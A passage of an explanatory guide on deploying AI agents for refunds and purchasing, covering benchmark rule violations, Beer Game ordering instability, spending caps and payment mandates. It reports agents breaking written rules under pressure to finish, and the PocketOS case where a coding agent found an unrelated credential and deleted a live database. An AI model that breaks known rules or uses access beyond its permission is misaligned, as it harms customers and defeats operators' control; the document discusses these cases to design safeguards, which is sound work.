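The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. Lee and colleagues used a language model to examine a sample of document-rule violations under pressure, and it identified 87 of 98 cases in which the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Agents often broke the rule by using an emergency option meant for other situations. Half of the extra violations came before the software had sent the agent back at all, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause them.

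Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7%. The test covered no closed models, such as Claude or the GPT models that OpenAI sells as a service. Every scenario forced a conflict, so the 43.6% figure doesn't measure how often agents break rules in routine cases. The gap between the rows is more useful because only the rule's position changed. A retailer that keeps its refund conditions in a long manual should consider putting the most important ones in the agent's instructions and telling it that stopping is acceptable.

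### When the rule itself is unclear

Some measured errors may be the fault of the rule writers. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, argues that tests mark agents wrong for reading an ambiguous rule differently from the person who wrote the answer key. In tau2-bench's simulated airline, customers can't change flights on the cheapest ticket, but they may upgrade that ticket to a better cabin. The rules leave unclear whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight, so one agent may allow it and another refuse, but only one of them passes.

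Cao examined every clause for gaps, then looked at 1,968 runs by three models. Unclear rules affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks. Removing those seven tasks raises GPT-5's airline score from 60.0% to 64.5%, which cuts its failure rate by about a ninth. The other two models gain less than one percentage point each. The three models failed 305 airline runs in total, 53 of them on the seven tasks, so reasonable readings of unclear rules could explain at most 17% of the airline failures.

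The objection is therefore correct, but it explains only a minority of the airline failures and none of the retail ones. Mistakes in the answer key are a separate problem, and probably a bigger one for older scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose markedly when they dropped the faulty airline tasks. Neither problem readily explains the rule-breaking in Unfinished-Bench, where most agents in the judged sample wrote down the rule and then broke it.

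An unclear rule also makes agents less consistent. Results for the same model varied 1.62 times as much between attempts on the seven affected tasks as on the others. Cao recommends fixing the rule instead of the individual test. The maintainers of tau3-bench changed 29 airline tasks, including all seven, but did not change the rules. As a result, two tasks under the same unclear clause now have opposite correct answers.

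### From a test score to a company's own customers

A benchmark score is an average over tasks that its designers chose, often for their difficulty, and a company's customers bring a different mix. Suppose the invented retailer's 1,000 daily cases break down as follows.

| Type of case | Cases a day | Share wrong | Wrong a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | 800 | 0.25% | 2 |
| Address changes | 150 | 2% | 3 |
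| Complaints about damaged goods | 50 | 10% | 5 |

The agent gets ten cases a day wrong, or 1%. The same agent would get about 4% wrong on a test with equal numbers of each type of case. Both figures are correct, but only the 1% reflects the mix of cases this retailer's customers bring. Half of the ten daily errors come from the rarest type.

Overall rankings can mislead for the same reason. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Muse Glimmer 30B came twelfth overall but first in customer support, where it scored 68.0% and the overall leader scored 63.2%. A score also depends on the agent's instructions and tools, so it may no longer apply if a company changes them. Public tests are useful for ruling out weak models and learning which errors to expect, but they don't measure a company's own error rate.

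An agent that handles 26 representative cases without an error could still have a true error rate as high as about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, a company needs about 300 representative cases with no errors, because an agent with a 1% error rate would get through that many without an error only about 5% of the time. Running 30 cases ten times each can reveal inconsistency, but it doesn't replace 300 different cases because it adds no new kinds of customer.

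### Building a test from past cases

A retailer can draw these cases from its own records by sampling at random within each type. It should take extra cases of the rare, expensive types, then weight the results by how often each type occurs. Each case needs the customer's goal, the facts only the customer knew, and a copy of the database from before anyone acted, with names and payment details replaced by invented ones. Replaying the customer's old messages will not work, because a new agent will ask different questions. Banerjee and colleagues instead have a language model write each customer message in response to the agent's last reply.

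Past staff decisions are a poor answer key because staff made mistakes too. Two experienced employees can decide each case separately, recording the correct final database, the steps the agent must take and the records it must leave alone. If they disagree, the rule may be unclear. Cao's audit suggests checking for a situation the rule does not cover, a missing edge case, two rules that conflict or an unstated assumption. The company can then rewrite the rule or accept both answers. It also needs to confirm that the agent's tools can produce the correct result, as Banerjee and colleagues do by running a reference solution from a fresh database.

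Some test cases should have a second version in which the customer's claim is false. If the customer writes that she bought the kettle last week, the database in the second version would show a purchase three months ago. An agent that skips the date check passes the first version but fails the second, so the near miss becomes a visible error. Running each case five times, with some rewording, also gives an estimate of the agent's consistency.

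The people who write the agent's instructions should not see all the test cases, or they may tune the agent to the test. The retailer also has to keep adding recent cases, because old ones come from conversations with human staff, and customers may write differently or try different tricks once they know they are dealing with an agent.

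## Why agents' orders can swing when demand does not

A refund case usually ends with the conversation, so a tester can grade it on its own, but purchase orders affect one another. This week's order changes next month's stock, which changes the next order, and the supplier plans its own purchases around these orders. An agent whose orders differ slightly from run to run can end up with very different stock a few months later. Researchers study this problem with a management exercise called the Beer Game.

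### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

MIT built the game in the 1960s to teach supply-chain management. A retailer sells beer to customers and buys it from a wholesaler, who buys from a distributor, who buys from a factory. Each week, the factory decides how many cases to make, and the other players decide how many to order. In a common version, an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each week, a player pays $0.50 for each case in stock and $1 for each case in its backlog, meaning beer it owes but can't yet deliver.

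Each player sees only their own stock, backlog, incoming orders and incoming deliveries, so only the retailer knows what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

This one change can move the wholesaler's weekly orders from four cases to 68 and then to zero. Suppose each player wants enough beer, in stock or on the way, to cover three weeks of sales, and assumes that the latest week's sales will continue. The retailer starts with 12 cases. When customers buy eight instead of four, it has four left but now wants 24, so it orders 20. The wholesaler also has 12 cases and now owes the retailer 20, which leaves it eight short. It expects to keep selling 20 a week and wants 60, so it orders 68. A week later the retailer orders only eight, and the wholesaler, with far too much beer on the way, orders nothing.

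This growth in order swings from the customer up to the factory is called the bullwhip effect. Researchers measure it with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The effect is present if the orders a player places have a higher variance over the weeks than the orders it receives.

People make the swings worse by forgetting about goods that are already on the way. Flowr's ordering formula, which multiplies forecast demand by the lead time and subtracts current stock, would have the same effect if "current stock" left out goods on order. For a kettle that sells 20 a day, with a 14-day lead time, no buffer and 200 in stock, the formula gives an order of 280 − 200 = 80. The next day, stock is down to 180 and the formula gives an order of 100, although 80 kettles are on the way and 20 more would be enough. After three days, the orders total 300 kettles instead of 120.

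### Language models in all four roles

In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put language models in all four roles and concluded that systems using models such as GPT-5 and Llama 4 had overcome the bullwhip effect. The team published a more cautious study in May 2026. They ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model, with the same customer demand, instructions and delays in every run. The table gives the total cost for all four players. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

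| Model | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |

Qwen-3 4B, the smallest of the three models, did best. Its most expensive run still cost 80% more than its average run, though nothing outside the agents had changed.

### Measuring agent bullwhip

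The researchers call this problem agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip effect compares orders from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip compares the orders that the same player places in the same week of many identical games. It occurs when these run-to-run differences grow from one player to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next for the same player. For two neighbouring players in a given week, the ratio is

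Ψ = run-to-run variance of the supplier's orders ÷ run-to-run variance of its customer's orders

A ratio above 1 means that the differences grew. The invented numbers below show the orders for one week in four identical runs.

| Player | Orders in the four runs | Mean | Variance | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 0.5 | none |
| Wholesaler | 6, 8, 8, 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Distributor | 4, 8, 8, 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
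| Factory | 0, 8, 8, 16 | 8 | 32 | 4 |

The retailer has no ratio because customers buy the same amount in every run, and dividing by a variance of zero is impossible. The variance grows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times from retailer to factory. In one run the factory makes nothing, and in another it makes twice what customers will buy. A company that looked only at averages would miss this, because all four players order eight cases on average, the same amount customers buy.

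In the real runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly varied, while those of the distributor and factory varied most. Each player's orders also varied more as the weeks passed. An unusual order in week 5 changes the stock and backlog the agent sees in week 8, which changes its next order. Receiving feedback on their costs throughout did not make the agents' orders steadier.

### Separating the agent's part from the customers'

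In a real company demand varies too, so a manager who sees orders swing can't immediately tell whether customers or the agent caused it. The team splits the variance of an order into two parts:

total variance = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance between runs with the same demand

Suppose a wholesaler's agent faces low demand in half its games and high demand in the other half. With low demand it orders 6 or 10 cases, and with high demand 14 or 18, each equally often. The average orders are 8 and 16 cases, each 4 away from the overall average of 12, so the demand part of the variance is 16. Within each level of demand, orders differ from their average by 2 cases, so the agent part is 4 and the total variance is 20. Better forecasts or shared sales data could reduce the demand part but would leave the agent part, because the agent's orders vary even when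 it has the same information.

To isolate the agents' effect, the researchers ran the game again with customers buying four cases every week. Orders still varied considerably between runs, though little at the retailer and more further up the chain and later in the game. Agents with a stable ordering rule would have placed much the same orders in every run, so this is the clearest evidence that the agents themselves produce swings.

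The team also worked out mathematically how such differences should grow. In its simplified chain, each player forecasts demand by moving its last forecast part of the way towards the latest order, by a share λ, and keeps θ weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order. Each step up the chain then multiplies the variance by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

With three weeks of stock (θ = 3) and a cautious forecast (λ = 0.1), Γ is about 1.7. Customer demand with a variance of 1 then gives the factory's orders a variance of at least Γ⁴, or about 8. If each agent also adds random variation with a variance of 1, this adds at least 2 × (1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³), or about 21, which is more than twice the amount from customer demand. The 2 appears because an agent that orders one case too many this week tends to order one too few the next, so each deviation affects two orders.

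The formula assumes that the agents' deviations are independent and that orders can be negative. Neither is true of real purchasing. The formula explains why small differences can add up, but it can't predict how large they will be in a particular company.

### Why taking a vote did not help

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The team tried this for every order, with 10 answers and then with 100. Orders varied about as much as before, and taking the middle answer instead of the most frequent one made little difference.

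Voting removes accidental differences between answers, but the team blames most of the instability on the models' tendency to overreact to backlogs and overlook beer already on the way. If an agent usually responds to a backlog of 20 by ordering 20 more, even with 20 in transit, most of the 100 answers will contain the same mistake. Any small difference that survives the vote also changes the following week's stock, so the next vote starts from a different position. A company that asks three copies of one model to agree on a purchase order is likely to have similar problems.

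### A budget cap and further training

Two other remedies worked much better. The first capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many simulated games and training makes the more successful decisions more likely. The researchers compared games in groups and rewarded decisions that led to lower costs than the same player's decisions in the same week of the other games in the group. They trained the model on randomly varying demand and tested it on the standard game, so it could not memorize the test.

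| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Most expensive of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Untrained, with the cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Trained on all four roles | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The cap cut the mean cost by about 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45% without any change to the model, which matters because a company that rents a closed model may be unable to retrain it. In a 20-week version of the game, the cap also lowered the average cost for other models, by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, though Llama's coefficient of variation fell only from 46% to 37%. Adding the cap to the trained Qwen model brought little further benefit.

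But setting the cap required knowing future demand, which no buyer does. In the standard game customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, so the researchers could set the cap at twice that figure. A real company would have to use a forecast. If it expects to sell 20 kettles a day and allows its agent to buy 40, a promotion that triples sales will leave it short of stock. If sales halve, the agent can buy four times what customers want. The team acknowledges this but tested only the cap based on actual demand, so the 22% saving probably overstates what a forecast-based cap would achieve.

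In the version behind the $952 figure, training scored each decision by that player's own later costs, although the team attributes the training result to learning from costs across the whole chain. The shared element was the model, which learned from all four roles and then ran as four separate copies, each with information only about its own part of the game.

When the researchers instead trained four separate models, each only on its own role and costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They conclude that players who each learn to reduce their own costs do not learn to coordinate. For example, a retailer may cut its own backlog by ordering heavily and leave the wholesaler to deal with the swing in orders. It may also matter that each model was trained on only one role while the other three kept changing their behaviour. The experiment changed both the source of the experience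 and the number of models, so it can't show which mattered more.

In practice, a retailer and its suppliers are different companies that rarely tell each other their costs, let alone share a model. A retailer could train one model in a simulation of the whole chain, but its suppliers might use other agents, and the study did not test the trained model with agents it had not been trained with.

### Are the agents better than people?

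Long and colleagues compared their agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students playing in teams, although the later study refers at one point to "human experts". In the 20-week game, the student teams' average cost was $3,207 and GPT-5 mini's was $2,142, a third less. With a cap and shared demand data, a small Qwen model had a cost of $652, the basis for the claim that agents can cut costs by 80%.

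A few very expensive games pull up the students' average. Of the 11 teams counted, four spent more than $4,700, while the median team spent $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini's average. The students' average already excludes a twelfth game that cost $208,920. The students were therefore unreliable too, and a typical student team may have been as good as GPT-5 mini. Comparing GPT-5 mini with professional buyers who use ordering software would be a harder test.

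A small test by a company called Happily had the opposite result. In *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, four AI teams had average costs of $4,709 over 32 weeks, compared with $1,814 for two human teams. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but one AI factory ordered 80. The AI teams had the same instructions and demand, yet their final costs after 36 weeks ranged from $4,787 to $7,160, which fits the finding that identical agents produce different results.

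Happily sells a product for improving communication between employees, so it benefits from a result in which people coordinate better than machines. Some of its human players had played before. Claude Opus 4.8 designed the experiment, but a smaller, unnamed model placed the orders. Happily charged twice as much for stock and backlogs as the Georgia Tech version. At the Georgia Tech rates, its human teams would have spent only about $900, in a longer game. The two studies' human groups apparently differed from each other more than most of the models did, so "better than people" is a poor standard for approving an ordering agent.

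### What other studies found

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran their own Beer Game with the full GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and two weaker models. They ran it 32 times for each arrangement of agents, with weekly demand varying at random between zero and eight cases. All four models produced the ordinary bullwhip effect, with order variance rising by 74% to 82% along the chain. Like people, the agents gave too little weight to goods already on the way. The experiment supports poor ordering habits as an explanation, but because demand was random, it does not replicate the measurement of agent bullwhip.

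The same researchers tried a simple formula that adjusts its stock target to recent demand, and found no significant bullwhip effect. They counted this against the formula because they wanted to imitate people. A company would see it as an advantage, especially since a formula always gives the same order for the same numbers.

When Jiang and colleagues gave a better model to only the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that player's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. The better model still received only distorted orders from downstream and reacted to them more strongly. By contrast, *LLM Based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026) reports that adding a more capable model to a chain of Llama agents improved both stability and overall performance. A retailer therefore can't assume that a stronger model will make its suppliers' orders either more or less stable.

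The evidence on sharing information is also mixed. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, showing every agent the others' stock and backlogs reduced order swings for all four models. In the agent-bullwhip study, stock data often made the swings worse, while telling every agent what customers had bought that week lowered costs for every model tested. Giving agents five weeks of sales with an analysis of their volatility helped a weaker model, but the better models performed worse than they had with the current week's figure alone. Actual customer sales seem to be the safest data to share first.

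Most companies would start with a single agent ordering for one firm. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard ordering formula, a language model, and two combinations of them on 1,320 such cases, built partly from the sales records of the clothing chain H&M. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without holding any leftover stock, which is practically impossible. The scores below are for Gemini 3 Flash.

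| Who sets the order | All cases | Steady random demand | Unpredictable deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.802 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.653 | 0.353 |
| Model adjusts the formula's order | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.385 |
| Formula uses the model's estimates | 0.501 | 0.780 | 0.218 |

The middle column, where customers' purchases varied from period to period but followed no trend, is closest to the constant-demand experiment. The formula clearly beat the model there because the model sometimes treated random variation as a real change. When deliveries were late or never arrived, the model did much better than the formula, since only the model could detect a lost order. When running out of stock became much more expensive than holding it, the formula kept noticeably more stock, but the model alone barely changed its behaviour.

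Combining the two does not always help. *SabreAgent* (2026) reports that, on the same cases, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.460 alone and between 0.458 and 0.461 in the two combinations. SabreAgent itself uses a language model to design the ordering method rather than in every ordering period. If the finished method is ordinary code, it will give the same order for the same data, and a company can test it before any money is at stake.

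In a classroom experiment, Baek and colleagues also had 69 people play three of the cases. People who saw the model's recommendation and made the final decision scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the same system without a person. When people could only give the agent general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, so this lighter supervision brought no visible gain. Three simulated products are too few to show how a buyer with hundreds of orders would perform.

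### What to test before an agent places orders

Field evidence is scarce. The Stockholm café's ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours look like the same neglect of goods on the way, but nobody can rerun those two days to see whether the agent would repeat them. The simulations used small or older models, or at best GPT-5, and today's leading models may order more steadily. That is a reason to test a new model, since neither its general ability nor its average cost shows whether its orders are stable.

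A retailer can start by running the agent 30 times on one morning's records, including stock, goods on order, forecasts and supplier prices, without sending any orders. If the proposed orders for one product range from $4,000 to $12,000 and average $8,000, the average may be exactly right, but the retailer will send only one of those orders. This test is easy to run, but it misses differences that build up over time. To find those, the retailer needs to simulate several months, with each order changing the stock that the agent sees later. Some of the runs should hold demand constant, so that any difference between them must come from the agent.

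The most expensive runs deserve as much attention as the mean. GPT-5 mini's mean cost in the 25-week game was $3,927, but one run with the same demand cost $8,644. If one run in 100 goes badly wrong, there is only a 26% chance that a set of 30 will include one, so the retailer needs about 300 runs, as it does with customer-service cases. The reports from the worst runs also help the retailer choose a spending cap or an alarm for unusually large orders.

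A retailer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the agent's instructions. In the 20-week game, the researchers replaced a general instruction to minimize costs with one that named holding and backlog costs. GPT-4o mini's average cost fell by 44%, while GPT-5 mini's rose by 22%. The retailer should also run its ordinary reorder formula through the same simulation. If the formula's costs are about the same as the agent's and its worst case is milder, the retailer could let the formula set the quantities and use the agent for work the formula can't do, such as noticing from a supplier's email that a delivery will not arrive.

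## Limits on what an agent may do

A retailer that wants to cap refunds at $100 can state the limit in the agent's instructions or set the payment system to reject any larger refund. The instruction works only if the model follows it, and in Unfinished-Bench, agents sometimes broke even rules in the user's own instructions. The payment system only compares the refund with the limit, so it rejects a $150 refund every time, whatever the model has read or written.

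An authority limit is a bound that the receiving system enforces in this way. Telling the agent about the limit is still useful, because the agent can then explain to a customer that a colleague must approve her refund, instead of promising a refund that the payment system will block.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a login credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a credential that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the volume in nine seconds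 with a single request to Railway, which hosted the database.

The credential was a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and he writes that nothing warned him it could also delete databases. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane claims that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones for a single workspace, project or environment, and concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which one to pick.

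A token limited to the test environment should have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS wanted to manage domains, presumably those of its live service. The project tokens on Abdelwahab's list restrict where they can be used but not what they can do, so a token for the live project might have allowed the same deletion. PocketOS lacked a credential that could only change domains.

Railway also carried out deletion requests from software immediately, although it held deletions made in its dashboard for 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for both.

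Crane writes that renters arrived the next morning to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane later confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*.

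Crane's account is the source for the token's original purpose, the agent's task and instructions, and the trouble at the rental counters. He wrote it during the outage, after contacting lawyers. Railway has an interest in stressing that safer tokens existed. Crane and Railway agree that the agent found the token on a PocketOS machine and that the deletion took effect immediately.

Crane also published the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain itself generates new text. But the confession quotes an instruction against destructive commands whose examples all concern managing code, not databases. To obey it, the model had to extend it to a new case. Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and Railway's repairs suggest that Railway agrees on this point.

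### Credentials, reading and writing

The invented retailer's customer-service agent needs to look up orders and request refunds. A narrow credential would let it do only those two things, so no misunderstanding could lead it to delete a database table or pay a supplier. This protection fails if the agent can find a broader credential, as happened at PocketOS, where an agent gained the power to delete data by reading a file. Companies therefore have to keep other credentials out of any folder the agent can open. Credentials that expire after a few minutes do less harm if the agent finds one anyway.

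Separating read access from write access prevents a conversation from changing records that the agent only needs to read. The customer-service agent should be able to read the kettle's delivery date but not change it. This would not have prevented the false promise of Friday delivery, because the agent that handles suppliers' emails needs to write lead times and wrote the wrong one. Read access also needs limits, since an agent that can open every customer's file can give one customer another's address.

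### Suppliers and prices

An approved supplier list stops an agent from ordering from a company that nobody has checked. It fails when the supplier is acceptable but the terms are not. Zhang imagines a manufacturer whose system responds to a shortage by moving orders to a second supplier, within its programmed tolerance. The parts arrive on time but under a different warranty, and weeks later more of them turn out to be defective. A list that recorded the approved products and warranty terms for each supplier would have revealed the difference. The list also gives no protection if the agent can add suppliers to it.

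A price floor is the lowest price at which an agent may sell. A floor set at the purchase cost would have prevented the losses on tungsten cubes. But if a supplier raises its price and nobody updates the recorded cost, the agent can sell at a loss without breaking the floor. The agent can also give money away through refunds, which rose in the office shop as discounts fell, so a floor should apply to what the company keeps after discounts, credits and refunds.

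For purchases, the equivalent is a price ceiling. A high ceiling lets an agent overpay a little on every order, while a low one stops it from restocking when the market price rises.

### Caps per order, per day and per hour

The retailer's purchase orders average $8,000, so it might cap each at $12,000. That would stop a single huge order, but an agent could still buy $20,000 of stock by placing two orders of $10,000, perhaps only because that is the obvious way to finish the job. Fifty orders a day at the cap would total $600,000, compared with the usual $400,000.

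A cap per refund can be even weaker. Suppose the retailer's refunds are all under $100 and average the usual $60, and the payment system rejects any refund above $100. Then a software update breaks the link between customers and orders, and the agent approves all 300 of the day's refunds for the wrong people. The cap blocks none of them, and the retailer loses up to 300 × $60 = $18,000, or 50 times the usual $360, depending on how much it can recover.

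A daily cap limits the total, but it has to be higher than $18,000 because the retailer refunds that much on an ordinary day. A cap of $6,000 would leave 200 of the 300 customers waiting every day. The cap in the table is $24,000, enough for 400 average refunds.

| Day | Refunds attempted | Total without a cap | Effect of the $24,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 300 | $18,000 | None |
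| Every refund goes to the wrong person | 300 | $18,000 | None |
| The agent pays every refund five times | 1,500 | $90,000 | Loss falls from $72,000 to $19,200 |
| Busy day after a holiday, all claims honest | 500 | $30,000 | 100 customers wait |

When the agent repeats payments, the cap stops it after 80 customers have received five payments each. Of those 400 payments, 320 are surplus, which accounts for the $19,200 loss. The cap doesn't stop refunds to the wrong people, because the total looks normal.

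A daily cap therefore helps only if it limits something the fault increases. Suppose the retailer normally sends ten refunds a day to a card other than the one that paid, because the original card has expired or the item was a gift. It could cap these exceptions at $1,200 a day. The broken link would reach that cap after 20 refunds, so the loss would be $1,200 instead of $18,000. The retailer would need several caps, because each one suits a particular kind of fault.

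On the busy day, the last 100 customers have valid claims but wrote later than the others. If the payment system rejects their refunds, the cap causes 100 errors. The system could instead hold the payments for a reviewer. At five minutes each, the reviews would take just over eight hours and cost about $333, and some customers would wait until the next day. The retailer can raise the cap before a sale or a holiday, but a person has to make the change, because a cap that the agent could raise would be no more binding than an instruction.

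A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. If the retailer allows 60 refunds an hour, an agent that repeats payments needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to reach the daily cap, instead of perhaps a few minutes, so staff have more time to notice. Rate limits don't help against errors made at a normal pace, or against a single disastrous action such as the PocketOS deletion.

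Every daily cap needs a running total shared by all copies of the agent. If three copies of the refund agent each count only their own payments, they can pay out $72,000 under a $24,000 cap. Separate budgets for each supplier create a similar problem. According to documentation from Dakota, a payments vendor, adding a payee with its own budget raises the total the agent can spend, even though nobody has approved a higher amount. Dakota therefore requires customers to set an overall ceiling before they can add a payee.

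The budget cap that cut costs in the Beer Game relied on knowing future demand, so the savings from spending caps in practice are largely unmeasured.

### Ordering, approving and paying

Companies have long divided purchasing so that no one person can invent a supplier, order from it and pay the bill. The same separation of duties works for agents. One agent drafts the purchase order, a person or a separate system approves it, and the accounts system pays only when the invoice matches both the order and the warehouse's receipt. A faulty ordering agent can then draft a bad order but can't pay for goods that never arrived.

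Separation between agents has to exist in their credentials, because two agents with different names but the same password have the same powers. Separate credentials are not enough if both agents make the same mistake, as the shop agent and its CEO agent did with the onion contract. Separation also does not catch a wrong record that every department relies on, as with the late kettle order.

Each extra step also takes time. Waiting up to an hour for approval matters little for an order with a 41-day lead time, but it may make a café that needs bread tomorrow miss the bakery's deadline.

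### Messages from customers and suppliers

A model can't reliably distinguish text that carries the company's authority from text written by a stranger. Training can make it less likely to accept claims in messages, but a company should still assume that some message will eventually mislead the model. It should arrange its systems so that outside text can influence what the agent proposes but not what the agent is allowed to do.

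The simplest design keeps the limits in the payment system and gives only certain employees, not the agent, the credentials to change them. If a customer writes that a manager has approved a $500 refund, the payment system ignores the message and checks its own records for the approval. The retailer's software can also take the customer's identity from her login and attach it to every tool call, so the agent can access only her orders, whatever name appears in the conversation.

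A stricter design separates reading from acting. One model reads the supplier's email but has no tools, and it can return only a few fixed fields, such as a product number and a lead time in days. Ordinary code checks that the fields have the right form and passes them to the ordering agent, which never receives the email. The agent may therefore miss information that doesn't fit any field, such as a warning about a strike at the port. False values can also get through because the code checks only their form, so it would accept a lead time of 14 days when the correct figure is 41.

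Under any of these designs, a message can still mislead the agent within its limits. For example, a customer may get $60 they aren't owed. The limits should therefore be no wider than the job requires, even for an agent that has behaved well so far.

### How payment standards express a spending mandate

Several organizations are trying to write such limits in a form that shops, banks and card companies can all check. The most detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 for agents that shop for customers. It records the customer's permission in a mandate, a digitally signed file that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature.

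Suppose a customer wants her agent to buy a kettle when the price drops below $100. She signs an "open" mandate that states her limits, and when the agent finds a kettle for $79, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines constraints such as these:

| Constraint | Possible value | Test before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | Up to $100 | Is the price within the range? |
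| Allowed payees | Two named shops | Is the seller on the list? |
| Execution date | 1 to 31 October | Does the payment fall between these dates? |
| Recurrence | Monthly, at most 12 times | Has enough time passed, and are any purchases left? |
| Budget | $1,000 in total | Do this purchase and the earlier ones together stay within the budget? |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates the customer's authority from the agent's text. The customer approves the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code with no language model involved. The shop then checks the purchase, and the provider of the payment details checks the payment, also with ordinary code. The specification treats the agent as "a potential attacker". If the customer had approved a $100 limit and two shops, a misleading product page might persuade the agent to choose a worse kettle, but it could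 not raise the limit or add a third shop.

The agent drafts the mandate, so the customer has to read the screen before she signs. One company may also perform every role in the protocol, and the separation between roles then depends on how that company organizes its systems. Some wishes are hard to turn into constraints. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily enforce the $1,000 limit, but "close" needs a definition. A shop that is unsure can ask the customer to confirm.

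The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in whole cents, yet an example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. It doesn't state a unit for the budget. Two companies that read the same number differently could enforce limits that differ by a factor of 100.

Budgets are harder to enforce, because a signed file doesn't show what the agent has already spent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes an agent that makes several $70 purchases under a monthly limit. The first three comply, but the fourth could exceed the limit even though the payment credential is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong, so somebody has to keep a total across all the shops. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has proposed a shared service where the companies involved could record and look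 up what the customer authorized.

These standards are unfinished. AP2 is still at version 0.2. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, accepted AP2 and a related design from Mastercard as a starting point for its own specifications, and it plans to review and develop both. The 25 August 2026 version of UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol for transactions between shops and shopping agents, offers AP2 mandates as an optional extension. The extension works only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. EMVCo's framework is a draft that was open for comments until 30 September, and PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) described it as still in development on 2 October.

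American Express published its own framework on 13 October. The customer approves limits such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the agent receives a payment credential to use in place of her card number. The limits set the credential's scope, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the framework had no live integrations at the time.

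A retailer can limit its own agents without waiting for any of them. It already controls its refund and ordering systems, so it can enforce the same kinds of constraint there and keep the running total itself.

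## Checking an action against company rules before it takes effect

A refund can stay within every authority limit and still break a company rule. Suppose the agent proposes a $60 refund for a kettle bought 45 days ago, but the company allows refunds only within 30 days of purchase. The payment system would pay because the amount is under the $100 cap and the money would go back to the right card. To stop this refund, the retailer needs a pre-action check, an automatic test that compares a proposed action with company rules before the action takes effect.

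Models are poor at enforcing company rules on their own. *COMPASS* tested seven models on company rules in eight industries. The models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13–40% of the forbidden requests that researchers had designed to get past them.

### From a written rule to a test

Suppose the retailer's rulebook contains this passage: "We refund an item that arrives damaged if the customer tells us within 30 days of purchase. State the amount and get the customer's agreement before paying." The first step is to list the conditions and find the data needed to check each one.

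| Condition | Data | Where the check finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to this customer | Her identity, the order's owner | Login, order database |
| She wrote within 30 days of purchase | Date of her first message, purchase date | Case file, order database |
| The item arrived damaged | A photo of the damage | Case file |
| Refunds don't exceed the price | Price paid, earlier refunds | Payment system |
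| She has agreed to the amount | Her answer | A button in the chat window |

The rulebook leaves out the order's owner and the price because staff take both for granted, but code has to include them. Writing the test also settles an ambiguity about the 30 days, which are counted up to the customer's first message so that she doesn't lose her refund because the retailer was slow to reply.

The check then runs whenever the agent produces a refund request:

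```
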